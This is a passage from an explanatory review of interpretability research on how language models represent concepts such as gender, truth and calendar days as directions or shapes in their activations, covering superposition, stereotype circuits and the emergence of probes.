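|---|---|---|
| The direction found by optimisation | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping activations along the feed-forward direction changes the model's output, but most of this effect disappears when one removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, and swapping all of the feed-forward units has no effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. In a larger GPT-2 model, the researchers could also change which fact the model recalled by swapping along a direction in feed-forward units, but the same warning signs appeared.

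This objection applies less strongly to Roger's gender direction, because Roger changed the residual stream at every token, and all the information that reaches later layers passes through the altered activations. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream for this reason. But they also recommend tests beyond the effect on the output, such as removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read. Running such tests on the gender direction in GPT-J would help establish whether the model normally uses it.

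### Stereotypes and facts in the same circuits

One of Roger's tests counted the swap as a success if it changed a man's favourite colour from *blue* to *pink*. A direction that passes this test encodes a stereotype as well as the pronoun. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, examined this mixture in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. They looked for the components that produce gendered words, rather than using probes, and compared two kinds of prompt. In factual prompts, the gender follows from a word's meaning, as in "The sister is nice, isn't", which the model should complete with *she*. In stereotyped prompts, it follows only from an association, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't".

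For each type of prompt, the researchers searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between components that still reproduces at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour. To score the connections, they changed the input from a corrupted prompt to the original in five steps and added up each connection's estimated effect on the answer across the steps. They then ran each circuit on the other types of prompt.

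In Llama, the circuit for pronouns after stereotyped words recovered 87 per cent of the model's behaviour on words such as *sister*, compared with 88 per cent for the circuit built for those words. Transfer was weaker in the other direction: the circuit built for words such as *sister* recovered 75 per cent of the behaviour on stereotyped words, compared with 89 per cent for the stereotype circuit. On a related task, where the model has to state a person's gender, a circuit built from sentences with pronouns recovered 42 per cent of the behaviour on stereotypes, whereas the stereotype circuit fully recovered the behaviour on pronouns. Those two circuits shared 8 per cent of their combined connections, so the stereotype circuit is probably much larger and contains most of the connections needed for the simpler task. Veloso and Schütze describe factual and stereotyped gender as severely entangled.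 The stereotype circuits' success on factual gender supports this, but the weaker transfer in the other direction suggests that stereotypes require connections that plain facts do not.

The researchers then tried to remove the stereotypes by zeroing the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers, out of more than 450,000 in Llama's feed-forward layers. The table gives the average share of probability that went to the expected word. For the *GKnow* prompts, the alternatives were the opposite gender's word and a neutral one. For StereoSet, an existing bias test, they were an anti-stereotyped word and an unrelated one.

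| Prompts | Llama, before | Llama, after | OLMo, before | OLMo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 67.7% | 47.0% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| Factual | 91.5% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| StereoSet | 65.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% | 61.4% |

The change damaged OLMo's factual answers as much as its stereotyped ones. In Llama, the stereotyped answers changed more, and nearly all the lost probability went to neutral words such as *person*. But the share of factual prompts for which Llama gave the right gender the higher probability fell from 100 to 90 per cent.

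Some single neurons mix the two kinds of gender. Veloso and Schütze found one in OLMo's last layer that contributed to several of the tasks, and translated its output weights into words. The words were *spokesman*, *handsome* and *Brothers* at one end, and *she*, *her* and *woman* at the other. Someone who turned off such neurons and checked only StereoSet would see a slight improvement in both models but miss the damage to the models' knowledge about sisters and brothers.

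## Why concepts often lie along directions, and where they do not

A weighted sum of a language model's activations can often recover gender, latitude or truth, although the transformer's design does not guarantee this. Most explanations start from the fact that these models learn by predicting the next word. These explanations work well for the last layer and less well for the middle ones. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, do not lie along a single direction.

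### A weak and a strong hypothesis

In its weak form, the linear representation hypothesis is that a linear readout for the concept exists. In its strong form, it is that the whole activation is a sum of feature directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Each *a* is the direction of one feature, such as "feminine" or "written in French", and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised this version in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They point out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. A model may need many layers to compute whether a statement is true, and the hypothesis is only that it then adds the result to the activation along a fixed direction.

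Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. They object that a claim about "some features" can never be refuted, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as not being one of those features. A testable claim has to name the model, layer, concept and test data, and specify whether it is about researchers being able to read the concept or about the model using it.

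### A direction for measuring and a direction for changing

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form for the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation into probabilities for the next word. This step has a list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary, as long as the activation itself. If *x* is the activation and g(word) is a word's list, the model gives each word a probability proportional to e^(x·g(word)). It follows that

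log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (g(queen) − g(king))

The log odds between two words are therefore a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and the differences for all similar pairs point the same way, a single direction measures gender for all of them. Park and colleagues define a linear representation in the output step this way. An ordinary probe for gender could learn to rely on signs of French if French texts happened to be mostly about men, but this direction would not, because the differences between word pairs would not include those signs.

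The direction that measures a concept is often the wrong one for changing it. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with g(queen) − g(king) = (1, 0) and g(King) − g(king) = (1, 1).

| Added to the activation | Change in log odds, *queen* over *king* | Change in log odds, *King* over *king* |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

Adding the measuring direction for gender, (1, 0), makes both a feminine word and a capital letter more likely. Adding (1, −1) changes only the gender. In general, the direction for changing a concept has to be perpendicular to the measuring directions of all concepts that can vary independently of it.

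The two kinds of direction are linked by an inner product, a rule that combines two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. Under the ordinary rule, the gender and capital-letter directions in the example are 45 degrees apart. But training gives no reason to prefer that rule. One could stretch or skew all the output lists and apply the opposite change to the activations, and every probability would stay the same while the angles changed. Park and colleagues instead look for a rule under which independent concepts are perpendicular. They prove that such a rule also converts one direction into the other. With their estimate of it,

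changing direction = Cov(g)⁻¹ × measuring direction

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the output lists over the vocabulary. This has the same form as the corrected difference of means, but applied to the output lists instead of the activations. It depends on an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary, for example that knowing a word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even then, the theory allows many such rules, and the researchers chose a simple one without a principle for preferring it.

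They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, gender, capitals of countries and translations. For each word pair, they averaged the differences of the concept's other pairs and checked whether the pair's own difference pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs matched far more than random pairs did. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, even though it came only from the output lists. The gender direction did not separate the two languages. When they added the changing direction for gender to the activation for "Long live the", *queen* became the most likely next word and *king* eventually dropped out of the top five.

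The evidence about angles is weaker. Park and colleagues found that most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, but so are most random directions in a space this large. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection, arguing that the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. It raises the same objection to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. The exceptions to perpendicularity are more informative, because related concepts, such as the various verb forms, overlapped clearly, and random directions would not.

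Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the inner product helps predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another, across 17 models and four language pairs. Using an inner product of this kind did better than ordinary alignment in 50.3 per cent of cases. A version with randomly chosen axes and the same amounts of stretching did better than ordinary alignment in 51.0 per cent. So the particular axes gave no measurable benefit for this task, although the result isn't evidence against the existence of the concept directions themselves.

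### How next-word prediction can produce directions

The formula for log odds explains why the last activation must contain some information in linear form. The model can choose correctly between *he* and *she* only if a weighted sum of the activation's values separates the two cases. But the formula doesn't explain why the same direction should also separate *king* from *queen*.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive this from the statistics of text. Take texts that leave the gender of the next word open, and suppose that masculine words are 1.5 times as likely as their feminine counterparts, whichever pair one compares. A model that has learned these odds must satisfy

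x · (g(king) − g(queen)) = log 1.5

x · (g(man) − g(woman)) = log 1.5

for the activation *x* of every such text. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

x · [(g(king) − g(queen)) − (g(man) − g(woman))] = 0

The two differences are therefore equal within the space that these activations span, though they may differ outside it. The same argument explains constant offsets between word vectors if *x* is the vector of a neighbouring word and the odds come from how often words occur together. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier explanations of word vectors used a similar argument.

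The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that the ratio is constant. This holds if gender is independent of every other concept in the text, but a text about a monarchy and one about an army may favour men to different degrees. For concepts that depend on each other, the researchers prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional space. The derivation also excludes texts that settle the gender, such as one that begins "She is the", because the odds are then infinite.

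Their second argument covers those texts and relies on how gradient descent adjusts the weights. Write *v* for g(queen) − g(king), x_F for the activation of a text that requires a feminine word and x_M for one that requires a masculine word. The relevant part of the loss is approximately

e^(−v·x_F) + e^(v·x_M)

No finite *v* brings this to zero, so training keeps making *v* longer. As *v* grows, its direction approaches the one that separates x_F from x_M with the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two activations, so the differences for all word pairs approach the same direction.

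For a concrete case, let x_F be (1, 0) and x_M be (0, 1), keep both fixed, and let two word pairs start with differences at right angles to each other. If training follows the slope of the loss continuously, the equations have an exact solution:

| Training time | *queen* minus *king* | *woman* minus *man* | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 90° |
| 10 | (2.86, −2.40) | (2.40, −2.86) | 10° |
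| 100 | (4.68, −4.62) | (4.62, −4.68) | 0.8° |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the angle shrinks to zero for any number of word pairs, but only when the activations stay fixed, as they do here. In a real model, the activations and output lists change together. Linear representations still emerged in the paper's simulations, even when the concepts depended on each other in random ways. So the result plausibly doesn't depend on keeping the activations fixed, at least for data made up of yes-or-no concepts like those in the theory.

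Both arguments concern the output step, while most of the probes in earlier experiments read the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that linear readouts and interventions usually work best in the middle of the network, and that several of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones. They regard this poor match between theory and experiment as an open problem.

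Elhage and colleagues offer a more general reason, which also applies in the middle of the network. A neural network layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of its input. If an earlier layer has stored gender along a direction, a single unit in the next layer can therefore pick it out in one step, whereas later layers would first have to decode a more complicated form. A unit that compares its input with a template also naturally produces a direction, because it responds more strongly the better the match. These are reasons to expect linear representations to be efficient, but they don't prove that training finds them.

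### Facts that often appear together

None of these arguments explains why a linear map reproduces a model's answers about capitals much better than its answers about the heads of companies. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training text. They took 25 factual relations from the study by Hernandez and colleagues, built the linear maps in almost the same way, and counted how often each subject and its object, such as *France* and *Paris*, appeared in the same stretch of training text.

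The main measure was causality, the success rate of edits made with the map. Across relations, this rate correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of the average number of co-occurrences. Above a certain average, edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Model | Average co-occurrences at the threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1,097 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 4,447 |

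The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many examples as the larger one. The thresholds aren't strict, since some relations below them also had good maps.

Saved copies of the OLMo models from different stages of training make the result more convincing. After 41 billion of about two trillion training tokens, relations that had already passed the threshold were very likely to have good maps, even though the model was still weak overall. General improvement in the model therefore can't be the whole explanation. Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of the maps to estimate roughly how often a term appeared in the training text, including for a model they had not used to fit the estimate.

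But nobody tested the link by changing the frequencies, so it may not be causal. Relations that appear often also tend to have well-known answers, and the quality of the map was strongly correlated with how accurately the model recalled the facts. Frequency could matter only because the model learns frequent facts more thoroughly. This would fit the derivation from log odds, which assumes that the model has learned the right odds but doesn't predict any particular threshold.

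### More directions than dimensions

The strong form of the hypothesis seems to have a capacity problem. An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposal that models use directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

The number of such directions is enormous. If one draws *N* random directions in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap that a typical direction has with any of the others, measured as a cosine, is roughly

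√(2 ln N / d)

In 4,096 dimensions, this gives a cosine of about 0.08 for a million directions and 0.10, an angle of about 84 degrees, for a billion. The blog post *how much superposition is there* calculates an average largest overlap of 0.14 for 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and about the same for a billion directions in 2,048 dimensions. Arranging the directions carefully instead of randomly would hardly reduce the overlap.

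Superposition causes interference, meaning that a readout for one feature also responds slightly to every other feature present in the text. If ten other features are active at full strength and each overlaps with the readout by 0.1, they can together add as much to the score as the feature itself. Usually some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, but superposition still works well only if few features are active at once.

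Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how few. Suppose at most *k* features are active, and the total interference must stay below ε. It is enough for each overlap to be below ε/k. Putting this into the formula for random directions gives, for a typical feature,

d ≈ 2k² ln N / ε²

With a million features and an error of at most 0.5, a linear method needs about 2,800 dimensions when five features are active and about 11,000 when ten are. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the interference adds up, so a model that tolerates occasional errors could use fewer. The researchers prove that no linear method can do much better, whereas the number of dimensions a nonlinear method needs grows only about in proportion to *k*. So the strong form can be true when the weak form is false, because an activation can be an exact sum of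 feature directions even when no weighted sum reads the features accurately.

They also show that the features' storage directions don't all have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Each readout only has to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features, as (1, −1) was to the capital-letter direction in the two-number example. The angle between two probes is therefore poor evidence of how a model stores the two concepts.

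Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all five features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so the features interfered with each other a lot, and a nonlinear step filtered out some of the interference. The researchers are careful about applying these results to large models.

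Superposition is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the model's features. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measured the angles between the entries in several models' input tables. The average cosine was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, far from the 0 of perpendicular vectors. This doesn't refute superposition, because each word has many features, and words that share some of them should have similar vectors.

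### Days and months in a circle

A direction suits a quantity that runs from low to high, but the days of the week repeat in a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Both models represent the months the same way, and GPT-2 also represents the years of the 20th century along a curve.

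The researchers looked for features of any shape, not only circles. They grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and examined the part of the activation that each group produced. They then tested whether that part could be split into simpler features. Latitude and longitude, for example, would take up two dimensions but can be split into two features that vary independently. Breeds of dog would take up several dimensions but can be split because a text usually activates only one breed at a time. The days of the week could not be split in either way. In GPT-2, no matter how the researchers rotated the two axes, the position on one gave at least 0.95 bits of information about the position on the other.

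A circle makes calendar arithmetic easy. Each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, so the model can add three days to Friday by moving three steps around the circle to Monday. If the days lay along a line from Monday to Sunday, the same three steps would go past the last day. Engels and colleagues found such tasks for days and months, and intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved them. The results indicate that the models use the circles to calculate, and that no single direction is enough.

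A linear probe would not detect that the days lie on a circle. Suppose the readout for Monday points from the centre of the circle towards Monday. Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly. Seven such readouts would identify every day. The weak form of the hypothesis therefore still holds, as does the idea that activations are sums. But the assumption that each feature needs only one direction fails, and Engels and colleagues instead propose features of a few dimensions each.

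Concepts may often take up several dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, compressed activations from ELMo and BERT to a few numbers and tried to read part of speech from them. In one middle layer of BERT, 6 numbers were enough to get within five percentage points of the best accuracy for 45 tags, while randomly assigned tags required 128. These results came from a small neural network. Linear probes did slightly worse, so part of the information in this small space was apparently nonlinear.

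Other shapes depart further from the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table, as well as a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. When points surround a centre on all sides, a weighted sum can't read how far each one lies from it, so the layers are a counterexample to the weak form as well, though the network is not a transformer.

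An intervention is informative about how a model represents a concept only if it is restricted to something simple, such as a direction or a circle, that could have failed. If the researcher can use an arbitrary nonlinear function, a successful intervention proves very little. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts practically always produce different activations, so some function could recover the prompt from the activation, replace *his* with *her*, and return the activation for the new prompt. The output would then change exactly as intended for gender, or for any other concept, even if the model had no separate representation of it.

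### Different directions in different places

A concept can have a direction at every layer, but that direction can change between layers. The truth directions in Llama changed so much between the early and middle layers that a probe's answers on negated statements reversed. Activations at different layers have the same number of entries but do not necessarily share one set of axes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that comparing directions across layers requires an explicit map from one layer to the other.

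Yao and colleagues make a related point about a single layer. Suppose we change the units of one number in the activation, so that every value becomes 100 times as large. In a vector that moves masculine words to feminine ones, the entry for that number must also be multiplied by 100, but a probe's weight on it must be divided by 100 to give the same score. A probe and a vector for changing activations are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers, and the angle between them depends on the choice of units. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

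Acharya and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between output lists and activations. For Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, the differences between output lists lay mostly in directions where the lists vary a lot across the vocabulary, while the differences between final-layer activations lay mostly where the lists vary little. The formula for the changing direction predicts something similar, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance parts and enlarges the others. But linear probes also lay more in the low-variance directions, which the formula does not predict for a direction that measures. The experiment is not a direct test, because it used the activations of words such as *queen* on their own, and those activations predict the word after *queen*.

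### How the directions form

If next-word prediction creates concept directions, the loss should be sensitive to them while they form. Wang and colleagues measured this sensitivity in the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At each of 19 stages of training, they calculated the gradient, which is how much the loss would change in response to a small change in each number of the activation. They measured what share of the gradient's squared length lay within the directions a probe had found.

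In an activation of 1,000 numbers, a random direction accounts for 0.1 per cent on average. If a concept's direction accounts for 0.8 per cent, eight times as much, its score is log₂ 8, or 3. The researchers subtract from this the score of a probe trained on random labels and call the result Concept Energy.

The first peak in Concept Energy came before the fastest improvement in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For categories such as part of speech, the energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run and then declined, while the probes kept their accuracy. For some word statistics, such as how common a word is, the energy rose again much later.

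The order fits the idea that pressure from the loss creates the directions. But the comparison is somewhat biased toward this order, because it uses the earliest clear peak of one curve and the steepest rise of another. If the first curve has several peaks, choosing the earliest makes it more likely to come first. The directions also come from probes, and it is unclear what they represent early in training, when the probes hardly work. The method assumes a linear space for each concept, so it can't explain why the concepts are linear. The 12 concepts did not include gender or truth.

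Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied how a trained model builds the activation that a probe reads. They replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with a network of sparse features. They then traced which features contributed to a probe's score on a given prompt and which contributed to the next token, and removed features that appeared in only one of the two traces. The table gives their results for toxicity and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B.

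| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model has separate machinery for representing a concept and for producing its output. The toxicity results in Gemma support this. A model can represent an insult in a quotation as toxic and still continue with a neutral word. The separation is much less clear for truthfulness. Removing the truth probe's own features changed a quarter of the next tokens, and most of the truth score depended on features that also helped choose the next token. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that appeared only in the truth probe's trace left the probe's score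 unchanged.

The method also creates some of the separation itself, because it selects features that matter for one result and not for the other. It also checks only the next token. A feature that doesn't affect that token may still matter several tokens later, when the model has to label the statement true or false. Training rewards those later predictions too, so next-token training can produce a direction even when removing it leaves the next token unchanged.
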